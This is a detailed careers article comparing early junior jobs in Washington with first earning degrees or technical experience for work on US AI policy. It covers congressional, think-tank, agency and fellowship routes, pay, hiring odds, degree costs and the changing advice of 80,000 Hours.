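# Going to Washington early or building credentials first: choosing a path into US AI policy

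## The choice and how the advice has changed

US AI policy is the set of laws, budgets, agency rules and informal pressures by which American government shapes the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). A new graduate who wants to work on it can take a junior job in Washington now, perhaps answering phones for a member of Congress or assisting a researcher at a policy institute. Or they can first spend some years on a graduate degree or a technical job and arrive in Washington with stronger credentials. People can do both, so the dispute is mostly about which should come first.

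Much of the written advice comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do a lot of good, and from the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people with similar aims. These writers worry mainly about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so they judge a first job much more by the influence it might lead to than by its pay. Their evidence is mostly interviews, individual careers and practitioners' judgement.

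### Who makes AI policy

Congress writes federal law and sets a budget of roughly $6 trillion a year. People in Washington call both Congress and its staff the Hill. Some staff work for a single member and cover many subjects, while others work for a committee, where they specialise and are more involved in legislation. Stand-alone bills rarely pass, as 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* (November 2025) explains, so an AI provision usually has to be part of a bill that Congress must pass, such as the annual defence authorisation.

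Federal agencies turn laws and presidential orders into rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, controls exports of advanced AI chips. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests what advanced models can do and whether criminals or hostile states could misuse them. Most agency staff are career civil servants who stay when a new president takes office, while the political appointees above them usually leave.

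The White House has only about 2,000 staff, but they steer the agencies, and the president can sometimes do by executive order in days what would take Congress months. Few people start their policy careers there. Most arrive after years in Congress, an agency or a think tank, which researches policy and tries to persuade officials but has no legal powers. Think tanks have an uneven record of persuasion, and Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of one, the Woodrow Wilson Center, thinks most would fail most of the time if judged by whether government carried out their ideas. New administrations also recruit from think tanks that share their politics, and junior researchers sometimes follow a senior colleague into government.

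State governments also legislate on AI. California and New York have enacted transparency rules for developers of the most advanced models, though Congress could override them.

### What a first job is supposed to build

Career capital means the skills, knowledge, contacts, reputation and credentials that make a person more useful in later jobs. A credential is a formal mark of competence that employers recognise, such as a degree, a selective fellowship or experience at a well-known employer. 80,000 Hours suggests judging an early job by whom a newcomer will meet, what they will learn about policymaking and their subject, which skills they will practise, and how much the employer's name will help them later. By these criteria, an internship in Congress can be a better choice than a job that is nominally about AI, even though the intern will do almost no AI work.

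Some options combine work and study. A policy fellowship is a paid, fixed-term placement in government or a think tank; Horizon and TechCongress run two of the best known. A policy master's is a one- or two-year graduate degree in public policy, international relations or a similar field, and some people take one part-time while they work. Personal fit also matters, meaning how well someone is likely to do in a job compared with the other jobs open to them. Someone who hates networking may get little from a year working in Congress, even if it offers good contacts.

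Policy windows complicate the choice. These are short periods, often after a crisis, when large policy changes become possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When COVID-19 arrived, long-time biosecurity specialists very quickly became advisers on major decisions. 80,000 Hours concludes that people need both expertise and connections before a window opens, but this doesn't settle which to build first. The specialists had spent years learning their subject, which is a reason to study first, but officials also had to know whom to call, and being in Washington helps with that.

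A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they give for when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that automates AI research, will arrive. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The shorter someone's timelines, the greater the drawback of a long degree, because important decisions may be made before they graduate.

### From strategy research to the Hill

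In mid-2017, 80,000 Hours launched the detailed *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, written by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Wiblin, 2017). Brundage argued that there were few good proposals to promote, so analysing strategy and working out feasible solutions would probably achieve more than advocacy. Brundage also expected it to be years before practising long-term AI policy, as opposed to researching it, became especially critical, so people without clear credentials might do best to spend that time gaining knowledge and experience.

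*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a stronger version of the argument. It claims that much concrete policy work must wait until strategy research advances, and that most interested people, even very talented ones, will struggle to contribute directly in the meantime. It recommends that they build their abilities and try to reach influential positions.

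But Brundage also made the case for going to Washington early, so the guide already contained both sides of the later disagreement. Brundage saw no substitute for working in or around governments or corporations to learn what policymaking is like. The people doing the work carry much of the relevant knowledge in their heads, including how to influence decisions, who matters and what is politically possible. The guide therefore advised taking an internship in Congress, the White House or an agency if one came up.

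By September 2018, AI policy and strategy had risen to the top of 80,000 Hours' recommendations. The organisation's ranking that year, *These are the world's highest impact career paths* (2018), listed it first among ten "priority paths", all of which it called extremely competitive. *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (Bowerman, 2019) then made a longer argument for Washington. According to 80,000 Hours' announcement on the EA Forum, the article drew on interviews with three senior government officials, three federal employees in science and technology, three congressional staffers, and several outside advisers, researchers and foundation staff. This is a respectable number of interviews, but a small one for advice meant to guide hundreds of careers.

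The online version of 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) was revised in July 2023. It estimates how many people the field could use by assuming that at least 20 senior offices will need someone who understands advanced AI, and that a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior post. On those assumptions, 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 people should set out on the path. The result depends on the assumed 10% chance, and at 5% the field would need 400.

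Another calculation explains the article's emphasis on seniority. The federal government's discretionary budget was about $1.7 trillion in 2022. Dividing that by headcount gives roughly $700,000 a year for each federal employee and $425 million for each of the 4,000 or so political appointees. The method counts the same money several times, and 80,000 Hours guesses that it greatly overstates the influence of junior people and understates that of senior ones. If that is right, a newcomer should choose a first job more for the senior positions it could lead to than for the work itself.

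80,000 Hours advised against entry-level jobs in the executive branch because it thought promotion from the bottom of the bureaucracy was very difficult. It preferred that people first get a law degree or a relevant master's and start higher up. Conventional credentials help in Washington because it is large and people there often have to judge strangers quickly. 80,000 Hours made an exception for jobs in Congress, which it preferred to graduate-entry federal jobs because staffers learn more and make better connections, though even there it favoured interning during or after a master's. It ranked jobs at leading AI companies first among the routes into policy, followed by fellowships that come with a government post.

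The clearest preference for technical study appears slightly later, in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (Todd, 2021), a career review that 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd posted to the EA Forum on 9 November 2021. The text may be older than the post, since it describes the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that opened in 2019, as new. Todd's top recommendation for graduate study was machine learning, for anyone who could get into a top-ten computer science school. Law school came next, if the school was Yale or Harvard, then international relations for people inclined to research and strategic studies for those inclined to implementation. The review covered AI companies and academic institutes as well as government, which probably helps explain why machine learning ranked higher here than in the article on Washington, where law, policy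 and machine learning degrees ranked about equally. Todd also suggested general entry-level policy jobs as a first step, listing them after graduate study and work at a top AI company.

The advice changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2019, 80,000 Hours described roles that "may one day allow" people to work on the most relevant areas of AI policy; its 2023 revision dropped "one day". The revision also suggests that career capital directly related to AI may now be an advantage. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, posted to the EA Forum the same year, treats policy and technical experience as parallel routes into the field. It also lowers the technical bar considerably, noting that most Washington jobs have no specific degree requirement and that people who consider their technical credentials modest, such as a bachelor's in computer science,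 often find that Washington values their knowledge highly.

By November 2025 the emphasis had moved to getting into policy work. 80,000 Hours' guide to the policy landscape advises people to use their early years to get a foot in the door, build relationships and learn how policy works, then use those relationships and that knowledge to move to more targeted jobs. 80,000 Hours also thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. It has become less keen on PhDs for policy careers, and recommends shorter or part-time master's programmes to those who expect the key decisions within three to five years.

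The advice has changed only in part. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a later review written as the 2026 midterm elections approached, still describes policy master's degrees, law degrees and relevant PhDs as often required or strongly preferred for senior roles. It still advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step. But it no longer lists studying machine learning at a top school first, and it gives more weight to Congress, where a strong intern can reach an influential job in a few years without a graduate degree.

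### Which of the early reasons still hold

Todd did not explain why machine learning came first. Other advice from those years suggests three likely reasons, some of which hold up better today than others.

The field was young. Todd described a shortage of mentors and jobs, and key questions that nobody had yet formalised. Someone who could do original research therefore had more to offer than someone who knew how to get a bill through Congress. This reason has weakened most. In 2023, 80,000 Hours could still find few concrete proposals ready for adoption. It now thinks implementation, which includes drafting language that holds up and getting agencies to agree, is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. People learn this work mainly by doing it, which favours an early start.

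Few officials understood machine learning. Speakers lamented the government's lack of AI expertise at every national security and technology conference that 80,000 Hours attended. The complaint also came from outside effective altruism. *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2020) raised it in response to a call for ideas from the chairs of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. 80,000 Hours still sees too few people with both technical and policy expertise. But officials mostly need someone who can explain the technology and its limits accurately, and 80,000 Hours says this does not take a frontier researcher. The shortage is therefore a reason to learn a fair amount about AI, but a much weaker reason to get a research degree from one of ten departments.

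Newcomers could also do harm by pushing proposals too soon, and this remains just as serious a concern. Brundage warned that advocates could make an arms race more likely if they tell officials that machine intelligence will bring an advantage over rivals but say too little about cooperation. He also warned that weak or sensational analysis could discredit the whole field. 80,000 Hours later added that advocates might win a mediocre policy at the expense of a better one, or set a precedent that someone dangerous exploits years afterwards. Officials who have a bad experience with one member of a small community may also distrust the rest. Government is slow to correct itself, and reversing a harmful policy is much harder than withdrawing a misguided think tank report.

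All this is a good argument against inexperienced people running campaigns or drafting rules alone, but a weaker one for staying away from Washington. A junior staffer usually works under people who know the politics, and has limited power to do damage while learning. A machine learning student gains the valuable ability to spot a technically foolish proposal, but learns very little about how a warning will sound to a committee chair or which party will use it to attack the other. 80,000 Hours recommends getting trained, building a network, drawing on the field's accumulated wisdom and taking on projects that match one's abilities, all of which a person could do in Washington or while studying machine learning.

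Both camps want newcomers to build career capital before they try to change much, but they disagree about where it builds fastest. Supporters of an early move point to contacts and tacit knowledge, which are hard to get from outside Washington. Those who favour credentials reply that a degree lets people start in more senior roles and makes strangers take them more seriously. Neither side has much evidence beyond testimony. For instance, 80,000 Hours describes the belief that Harvard and Yale law graduates rise further in government as received wisdom in Washington, and says it has collected no data to support it. Even good data would need careful interpretation, because people who get into Yale might have risen quickly without the degree.

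## Taking a junior job in Washington first

Someone who goes to Washington early usually starts in Congress, a think tank, a federal agency or a policy fellowship. Congress asks for the fewest credentials. The House publishes its payroll, so solid figures are easiest to find for its junior jobs.

### Congress

An intern in a member's office answers phones, sorts mail, shows visitors around the Capitol and sometimes writes up hearings for the policy staff. The first permanent job is usually as a staff assistant, who runs the front desk, or a legislative correspondent, who drafts replies to voters. The next step is to become a legislative assistant, who covers several policy subjects for the member under a legislative director.

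Few offices care what an applicant studied. In Roll Call's *Hill Climbers How to Climb Up Capitol Hill's Employment Ladder* (2011), a staffer named Weaver, who was hiring others by then, put character and work ethic ahead of subject knowledge because colleagues spend 10 to 12 hours a day together. Ties to the member's home state and a recommendation from someone the office trusts also help. Offices hire when somebody leaves. Finding a vacancy may take months, and it can close within days. Recent graduates often intern while they look.

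Thomas and Clein, in *How to Climb the Hill*, interviewed 74 congressional staffers, most of whom had started with an internship that led to a job offer or a referral. Because everyone they interviewed had already got a job, their sample overstates how often internships lead to one. Awan, in *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, used House payroll records to look at interns as a whole, and found that only 13% of those since 2009 had stayed in the House or returned to it. Some of the others went to the Senate, an agency or a think tank, and many were students who never planned to stay.

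Permanent entry-level jobs have also become scarcer. Awan, a former director of strategy in the House's administrative office, counted about 1,883 staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides in 2016 and 1,574 in 2025, a 16% drop. More than 5,750 interns worked in members' offices in 2025, between three and four for each of those jobs.

The pay figures below come from *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research arm. The figures for time in post come from an older study by the same agency.

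| Job in a House member's office | Median pay, 2025 | Median time in post, 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | $60,007 | 0.9 years |
| Legislative correspondent | $61,250 | 0.8 years |
| Legislative assistant | $77,983 | 1.2 years |
| Legislative director | $119,400 | 1.7 years |

These short tenures fit with 80,000 Hours' advice on promotion. In *Congressional staffer*, it writes that newcomers can often move into legislative work after one to two years of administration and helping constituents. It also thinks a strong performer may go from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years. But the tenure figures include people who quit as well as those who were promoted, and they measure only time served so far, so they understate how long staff eventually stay. Promotion also tends to be slower in the Senate, where going from staff assistant to legislative assistant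 can take three to five years.

From there people move to committees, agencies, think tanks or lobbying firms. Many choose lobbying, and 866 members of Congress and staffers went into it in 2025, according to LegiStorm's *Revolving Door in Congress*.

### Think tanks

A junior researcher gathers evidence, drafts parts of reports for a senior colleague and helps to run events. A bachelor's degree can be enough, but competition is stiff. Brundage (2024), who was managing a policy team at OpenAI, had the impression that AI policy had too many junior researchers for the jobs available and too few senior people to supervise them. Brundage knew of no data on this, and the market may have changed since. Brundage thought no formal credential guaranteed that a candidate would be useful, but gave a lot of weight to written work. Applicants can build up such work by publishing analysis while they hold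 another job. Each think tank runs its own hiring, so there is no standard wait.

The main advantage of a think tank over Congress is time to work on AI itself. Technical expertise also matters more in think tanks and agencies than in most congressional jobs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (February 2026). Many junior congressional staffers come from think tanks, where they built some credibility and contacts, so a newcomer who would prefer Congress loses little by starting at a think tank.

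80,000 Hours thinks three years as a congressional staffer often signals deeper and more applied political knowledge than three years at a think tank. This is plausible, because staffers see firsthand why good proposals fail. But the claim is about how Washington employers read a CV, and 80,000 Hours offers no hiring data to support it. For a job that depends on AI expertise, employers could easily value the think tank experience more.

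### Federal agencies

Agency jobs are slow to get. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, report that federal hiring takes 98 days on average, more than twice as long as in the private sector, based on data published in 2020. A security clearance can take from months to more than a year. Most agency jobs also require US citizenship, but some congressional jobs are open to green card holders.

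The work varies so much that there is no typical first year, but agency staff usually have narrower portfolios, steadier hours and more job security than congressional staff. But 80,000 Hours warns that promotion from the bottom is slow in an agency.

Getting a job at a federal agency has become harder since the start of 2025. President Trump froze most civilian hiring that January, and in February ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows Program, the best-known route into agencies for people with new graduate degrees. 80,000 Hours still mentions that programme as a way into the White House, but this advice is out of date. The U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year government fellowship for early-career technologists, has since graduated its largest class so far, according to its *Celebrating Largest Ever Digital Corps Graduating Cohort*. But those fellows joined before the freeze, so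 their graduation is weak evidence about current openings. Anyone planning on an agency job should check that the route still exists before committing a year to it.

### Fellowships

Fellowships avoid much of the slow hiring, and fellows often work on technology from the start. According to a Rutgers listing, Horizon gives fellows ten weeks of part-time remote training, then funds them for one to two years in an executive branch office, Congress or a think tank. Applicants need no policy experience, and green card holders are eligible, according to the LessWrong post *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*. For the 2026 cohort, the funding directory Grantable lists annual pay rates of $113,000 for fellows and $75,000 for junior fellows. The junior fellowship is a six-month think-tank placement for recent graduates, and its annual rate is a quarter higher than the median House staff assistant's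 pay.

TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. Applications for its January 2026 intake closed on 8 July 2025, according to WISP's *Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, so fellows waited about six months to start. The intake offered up to 20 places, split evenly between the two parties' offices, and 15 fellows took up posts, as TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* reports. After an orientation, fellows advise on subjects such as AI, cybersecurity and export controls. TechCongress at first looked only for people with science or engineering backgrounds but has since taken journalists, economists and public health researchers.

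Fellows can get close to power quickly. TechCongress describes one, Victoria, who worked in Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office during the pandemic, and credits her with helping to secure $7 billion for internet access. But programmes naturally tell their best stories, and it is hard to know how much of the money depended on one fellow.

Both programmes report good results for their alumni. Horizon's job advert *Senior Program Associate Accelerator Fellowship* reports more than 80 fellows placed since 2022, another 35 in 2026, and a placement rate of 100%. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) cites Horizon's figure that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles. The placement rate counts only the posts that fellows hold while Horizon is funding them, so it is weak evidence about their later careers.

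TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the program's 130 fellows, or 27%, became full-time congressional staff. TechCongress also says that two-thirds of its alumni work in the public sector or "social impact" fields. Horizon's 90% covers policy and government jobs of every kind, not just those in Congress, so comparing it with the 27% doesn't show that Horizon does better.

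A selective fellowship also picks people who would probably have done well anyway. Linos and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing how employment changed over time for fellows and for finalists who did not take part. They followed 2,141 people from four other public sector programmes, including the Presidential Management Fellows. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap then narrowed but lasted at least eight years.

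This is the best evidence that a fellowship changes careers, and it is much better than alumni counts. But 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point afterwards, so not every alumnus who does so is there because of the programme. The organisers also didn't choose between finalists at random, so the fellows may have been stronger or keener candidates. And the study measured whether people worked in government, not whether they influenced anything there.

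### The case for starting early

Some independent evidence suggests that contacts made in Washington matter. 80,000 Hours cites a study of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. Their revenue fell by an average of 24% when that senator left office, which suggests that clients were paying for access to a particular person. Lobbying is a special case, but senators and their aides presumably rely on people they know in other matters too. The study also suggests that a network built around one politician can lose much of its value at an election.

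Junior staff may have some influence before they are promoted. In a 2015 dissertation that 80,000 Hours quotes, Sara Hagedorn found that staff in the most junior positions helped develop ideas and present them to their member of Congress. Much larger opportunities for influence come later. Government employees told 80,000 Hours that some individual staffers on appropriations committees, which decide agency spending, had raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more.

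80,000 Hours admits that there isn't much evidence on what staffers achieve. It spoke to one current staffer, one former intern and two senior federal employees, and otherwise relied on books, articles and a few academic studies. This evidence is enough to establish that some staffers matter a great deal, but a newcomer can learn very little from it about the odds of becoming one.

Ryan Thompson rose on Capitol Hill without an advanced degree. After four years in the Marines and a bachelor's degree at Texas A&M, Thompson interned with the House Veterans' Affairs Committee and got a first Hill job there in 2001. Thompson moved to Representative Joe Barton's office in 2002 and was Barton's chief of staff by 2011, according to Roll Call. Reaching the top staff job in a member's office within ten years is impressive, but Thompson's career was not in AI policy, and the rise took much longer than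 two to three years.

Cases like this can't show how junior jobs usually turn out, because Roll Call profiled people who had advanced, and staff assistants who quit after 18 months rarely get profiled. A fair estimate would count how many of the people who started in a given year reached a policy job. Awan (2026), in *Testimony of Omar Awan*, told a House subcommittee that members and staff have no shared understanding of how salaries progress over a career or where people tend to leave. Awan had already used the payroll records to track House careers over time, so an answer may be possible, at least for people who stay in the House.

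### The costs of starting early

A newcomer who cares about AI may spend the first year on almost anything else, since even a legislative assistant often has to cover many unrelated subjects. Supporters of this path reply that it is easier to take on AI work from inside an office, especially as turnover is high and somebody has to take over when the colleague who handles technology leaves. This is a good answer for people who would find the other work interesting, but those who would resent it should probably try a think tank or a fellowship first.

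Low pay is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The median House staff assistant earned 34% more in 2025 than in 2016 after inflation, though the medians cover only people who kept the same job title for the whole year. The House also set a minimum salary of $45,000 in January 2025. But $60,000 still doesn't buy much in Washington, and anyone who could get a software job would give up a lot of money.

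The hours make the pay look worse. 80,000 Hours says weeks of 60 hours or more are common when Congress is in session. Someone who worked 60 hours a week for 50 weeks on the median staff assistant's pay would earn about $20 an hour, though few offices keep up that pace all year. This objection is hard to answer. Some people enjoy the intensity and others burn out. An internship is a fairly low-commitment way to find out which is more likely.

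Party attachment is harder to undo. Congressional staff almost always work for one party, and few switch later. 80,000 Hours warns that even past donations can tie someone to one party for many roles, and that people may lose access to political appointments while the other party holds the White House. This may matter little to people with firm political views, and working for the minority party still builds career capital. Those who want to be able to work with either party would do better in a nonpartisan think tank or the civil service. The choice of party also affects job stability. In 2025, Republican House offices had nearly 75% more staff turnover than Democratic ones, according to LegiStorm's *Congress and State Legislatures 2025 in Review*.

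Staff can also lose their jobs when their member retires or loses an election. By 29 May 2026, 72 members of Congress were retiring or running for another office, according to Michigan Public's *The record-setting pace of retirements from Congress continues, led by Republicans* (2025, updated by NPR in June 2026). Many of their staff will need new jobs when the next Congress begins in January 2027. That will be a good time to apply because newly elected members will have whole offices to fill, but first-time applicants will be competing with experienced staff who have just lost their jobs.

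## Earning a degree or technical experience first

A graduate degree keeps its value if its holder loses a job because of an election, and experience working closely with advanced AI is still rare in Washington. But either route can take years, and a full-time master's can cost well over $200,000 in fees and lost pay.

### How the options compare

The fullest comparison of degrees is *US Policy Master's Degrees*, an EA Forum guide that draws on several years of policy work in Washington and conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals. 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* is a version of the same text, so it is not independent evidence.

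Most of the lengths in the table below come from the guide. The price of a policy master's is the tuition for Georgetown's degree in security studies. The university's *Admissions and Tuition* lists it at $2,758 per credit for 36 credits. The law school price is a national average from late 2022, reported in WTOP's *Law vs Public Policy* (2023).

| Route | Usual time | Price | What it teaches | Where it helps most |
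|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy master's | 2 years | About $99,000 | How government works, policy writing, some economics and statistics | Agencies and think tanks |
| Law degree | 3 years | About $206,000 | Legal research, writing and argument | Government legal work, legal advocacy, senior policy posts |
| Technical master's | 2 years | Varies | Machine learning or another technical field | Technology work in agencies and think tanks |
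| PhD | 5–6 years or more | Often funded | Original research in one field | Science agencies, senior research posts, universities |
| AI company or safety research | A few years | None, as it is paid work | How developers build and test current models | Technical advice on AI |

The guide favours a policy master's for most people because it is usually the shortest and cheapest of the degrees and the most relevant to policy work. At the main Washington policy schools, most professors are part-time teachers with policy jobs, and many students work in policy alongside their classes. Some agencies and think tanks take only graduate students as interns, or strongly prefer them. The classes can be less useful. One student who had majored in applied maths found the core economics and statistics courses largely redundant, so for someone with that background, most of the degree's value would have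 to come from the contacts and internships.

Law school suits people who want to be government lawyers or shape policy through legal advocacy, can get into a top school, and would like a well-paid alternative to policy. It is a riskier choice for everyone else. America's Future (2015) warns in its Washington career advice that law school narrows people's options, because graduates take law firm jobs to pay off their debts and then can't afford the pay cut to return to policy. This is an old opinion piece without data, but law graduates' debts make the claim plausible.

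The guide doesn't recommend getting a technical degree just to enter policy. Technical master's programmes have heavy workloads, which leave less time for internships, and they teach little about government. This advice differs sharply from 80,000 Hours' early preference for machine learning. A technical degree still makes sense for someone who would want one anyway or is aiming for a job that requires one.

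### Where credentials count

Credentials matter least in Congress. The guide cites a survey of Washington-based congressional staff in which 39% had only a bachelor's degree and 38% had a graduate degree, while the rest didn't report their education. Among all staff surveyed, 23% had a master's degree, 13% a law degree, and 2% a PhD. Committees care more about degrees than members' own offices do.

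The White House is more selective, but how much a prestigious degree helps depends on the president. 80,000 Hours reports that 41% of mid- or senior-level White House staff under President Biden had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in President Trump's first term. These figures are about prestige and are weak evidence about the value of a master's itself. Georgetown and Johns Hopkins, the two universities the guide most recommends for policy, aren't in the Ivy League. 80,000 Hours also thinks strong networks and proven expertise can sometimes make up for missing credentials.

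Older think tanks had a larger share of scholars with PhDs than newer ones, according to figures from Drezner's 2017 book *The Ideas Industry* quoted in *US Policy Master's Degrees*. In a group of think tanks founded before 1960, 53% of scholars had PhDs, compared with 23% at those founded between 1960 and 1980 and 13% at newer ones. A newcomer who wants to do AI research at a young think tank may therefore need a PhD much less than the field's academic reputation suggests.

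Federal agencies have the most formal rules about credentials. Most use the General Schedule, a pay scale from GS-1 to GS-15. A bachelor's degree generally qualifies someone for GS-5, a master's or law degree for GS-9, and a PhD for GS-11. Relevant work experience can often substitute for the degree. The advantage of a graduate degree is also smaller than it looks because many professional jobs promote people from GS-5 to GS-7 and then to GS-9 at yearly intervals. Someone who gets one of those jobs straight after college could reach GS-9 in about two years, the time a master's takes, while earning a salary.

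Graduate degrees are more common at higher levels of the GS pay scale. About 13% of GS-9 employees have a master's or equivalent and fewer than 1% have a PhD, compared with 32% and 14% at GS-15. But 42.5% of GS-15 employees have only an undergraduate degree, so a graduate degree isn't essential everywhere. These figures also don't measure how much degrees help people get promoted, since many agency employees earn a master's mid-career. Individual offices can also have much stricter requirements. At the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and regulations, almost 90% of staff have graduate degrees.

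### PhDs and technical training

80,000 Hours generally thinks PhDs aren't worth the time for people who want policy careers, because they can take six years or more and the benefit is usually small outside academia and certain technical niches. It makes exceptions for people who have already started a PhD, who would do one in the UK (where PhDs are shorter), who are aiming for particular executive branch jobs where a PhD helps, or who want research-heavy roles outside US policy.

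Some influential executive branch jobs often go to people with PhDs. Many senior officials at the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health have one, as do many of the programme managers who choose research projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Most staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy have a PhD in science or engineering or a similar degree, though the office doesn't strictly require one.

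There is also a broader case for technical training in government. An official deciding whether developers may publish a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, needs to know that outsiders can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards at a small fraction of the original training cost. An official who doesn't know this could approve an ineffective rule, though learning it doesn't require a PhD.

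A better defence of the PhD is that the research is itself work. A student might develop tests for dangerous capabilities, or methods for checking whether a country is complying with limits on AI chips, and officials could use the results long before the student graduates. In that case, not all six years would be preparation. The guide's reasons for choosing a PhD include the chance to research relevant policy topics and the funding that many programmes provide.

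This defence depends heavily on the project. Universities have much less computing power than leading AI companies and often lack access to unreleased models. A supervisor may also care more about publications than about what officials need. A student whose thesis has nothing to do with policy is still spending most of those years on preparation. Before accepting a place, an applicant should find out how freely past students chose their topics and whether anyone outside the university used their results.

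Someone who wants a US PhD should usually skip the master's. American programmes tend to begin with one or two years of courses roughly equivalent to a master's, so taking both degrees means repeating much of the work.

### Working at an AI company or in safety research

80,000 Hours now thinks that work in industry, technical research or another AI-relevant field is often more valuable than a generic policy background. It offers no hiring data, but the case for this view is fairly strong. Someone who has trained or tested recent models knows which safety measures are practical and roughly what they cost, while a university course can easily be a year or two behind. Working in the field also pays a salary, so it avoids the largest costs of a degree.

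This knowledge goes out of date quickly, though. An engineer who left an AI company three years ago may know less about current models than a think tank researcher who uses them every day. General technical judgement and contacts who still work at the companies stay useful for longer.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. Federal law bars executive branch employees from working on matters that would affect their own finances, so a former AI company employee who still owns shares may have to sell them before working on AI rules. Even after a sale, colleagues may wonder whether the newcomer still favours the old employer or hopes to return, and a congressional office that wants stricter regulation may prefer to hire somebody else. It is hard to say how often this keeps people from being hired, but it probably matters less for a technical post that is difficult to fill than for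 a job negotiating with the companies.

Safety research at a university or an independent testing organisation avoids some of this distrust, though an organisation that depends on AI companies for money or access has its own conflicts of interest. Independent researchers may also know less about how companies make decisions. For someone who expects to work on regulation, being more widely trusted often makes up for this.

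People who stay in industry for a long time can find it awkward to move into policy. A software engineer who has led teams is too senior for a congressional internship but may have no policy experience for a mid-level job. *US Policy Master's Degrees* suggests that a master's may be the only way to make the move. This seems too strong, because technology fellowships exist partly to place such people. It would make sense to apply for those first.

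### Working first and studying later

As a compromise, the guide advises most undergraduates to work for one to three years, ideally in policy, and then take a policy master's, preferably in Washington and alongside a job. Many programmes there offer evening classes and lighter workloads to make this possible.

The best reason to work in policy before getting a degree is that people learn whether the field suits them before they pay for the degree. They earn a salary during a year in a junior job, whereas a student who realizes halfway through a master's that they dislike policy has already spent tens of thousands of dollars. People who start work early might also find that they don't need the degree, particularly if they are rising quickly on the Hill. But a single job is an imperfect test, because someone who hates the pace of a congressional office might do very well in an agency.

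Better admissions prospects are a weaker reason to wait. The average policy master's student is about 26 and has around three years of work experience, but this doesn't show that experience got them in. Top policy schools often accept between 15% and 50% of applicants, including some straight from college. Applying doesn't take very long either. *Policy school can be a really good deal*, an EA Forum post, describes spending about 40 hours on applications to four schools. Money may be a better reason to wait, since stronger applicants tend to get more financial aid. The post describes a friend who received full tuition and $35,000 a year from Howard University, and used the offer to get a matching amount elsewhere.

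Working first also helps people choose a degree. After a year on export controls, someone should have a much better idea of whether security studies, law or a technical subject would help most. Employers also tend to overlook unrelated jobs that came before a graduate degree, so trying different jobs is safer before the degree than after it. These claims are plausible, but the guide's evidence is experience and conversations. It doesn't compare the later careers of similar people who worked and studied in different orders.

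According to the guide, going straight to graduate school can still be right for people who have already tested their interest in policy through internships, have an offer from their first-choice school, or could finish a combined bachelor's and master's in five years. It can also be right for people who can't get policy work without the degree. The guide describes a few dozen applications without progress as a sign that an applicant isn't competitive yet.

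Students who are unsure can apply to a few top programmes in their last year of college and ask to defer. The risk is that, once they have an offer, they will be tempted to enrol just because it is the easiest next step.

### What a master's costs in 2026

Georgetown University's *2026-27 Graduate Program Cost of Attendance* lists tuition and mandatory fees of $54,483 for a student who takes 18 credits in 2026–27. Two years at that price cost $108,966. If the student would otherwise have earned $60,007 a year, the median for a House staff assistant, the lost pay is $120,014 and the total is about $229,000. This ignores tax, financial aid, price rises and any earnings during the degree, and leaves out rent and food because a staff assistant pays for those too.

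The total cost depends heavily on the salary given up. Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor whose salary figures are only a rough guide, puts entry-level AI policy pay at up to $85,000. Giving up that much would raise the total to about $279,000. Harvard Kennedy School's *Tuition and Fees* lists a higher price than Georgetown's, at $64,340 a year, or $128,680 for two years of tuition alone.

Studying part-time while keeping a full-time job saves about $130,000 compared with studying full-time, because the student loses no pay. At 12 credits a year, the Georgetown degree takes three years, one more than full-time study, and costs $99,450 in tuition and fees at current prices. It also takes up a lot of evenings, which would be very difficult to combine with 60-hour weeks in Congress. An agency or think tank job with steadier hours would fit better.

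Borrowing the money has also become harder. Graduate students could previously take out federal loans for the full cost of a degree. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Student Loan Provisions* (2026), most new borrowers have been limited to $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total since 1 July 2026. The limits for law and other professional degrees are $50,000 and $200,000. Harvard Kennedy School's *Student Loans* confirms that the $20,500 annual limit applies to its policy students.

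Georgetown estimates the full cost of an 18-credit year, including living expenses, at $84,653. After the federal loan, students still need $64,153 from savings, earnings, aid or private lenders. Law students can borrow more, up to $150,000 over three years, but that is about $56,000 less than the average cost in 2022. Part-time students have a lower annual borrowing limit, though most of them earn a salary.

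A court ruling in June 2026 changed which degrees count as professional for student loans, but it is unlikely to help policy students. The additions named in *Nursing gains 'professional' label for student loans after judge's ruling* (ABC News, 2026) are all in health fields, and the change is temporary while the government fights the case. *Trump admin's student loan limits push borrowers to private lenders* (Blake, 2026) reports that the loan caps were still in force in November.

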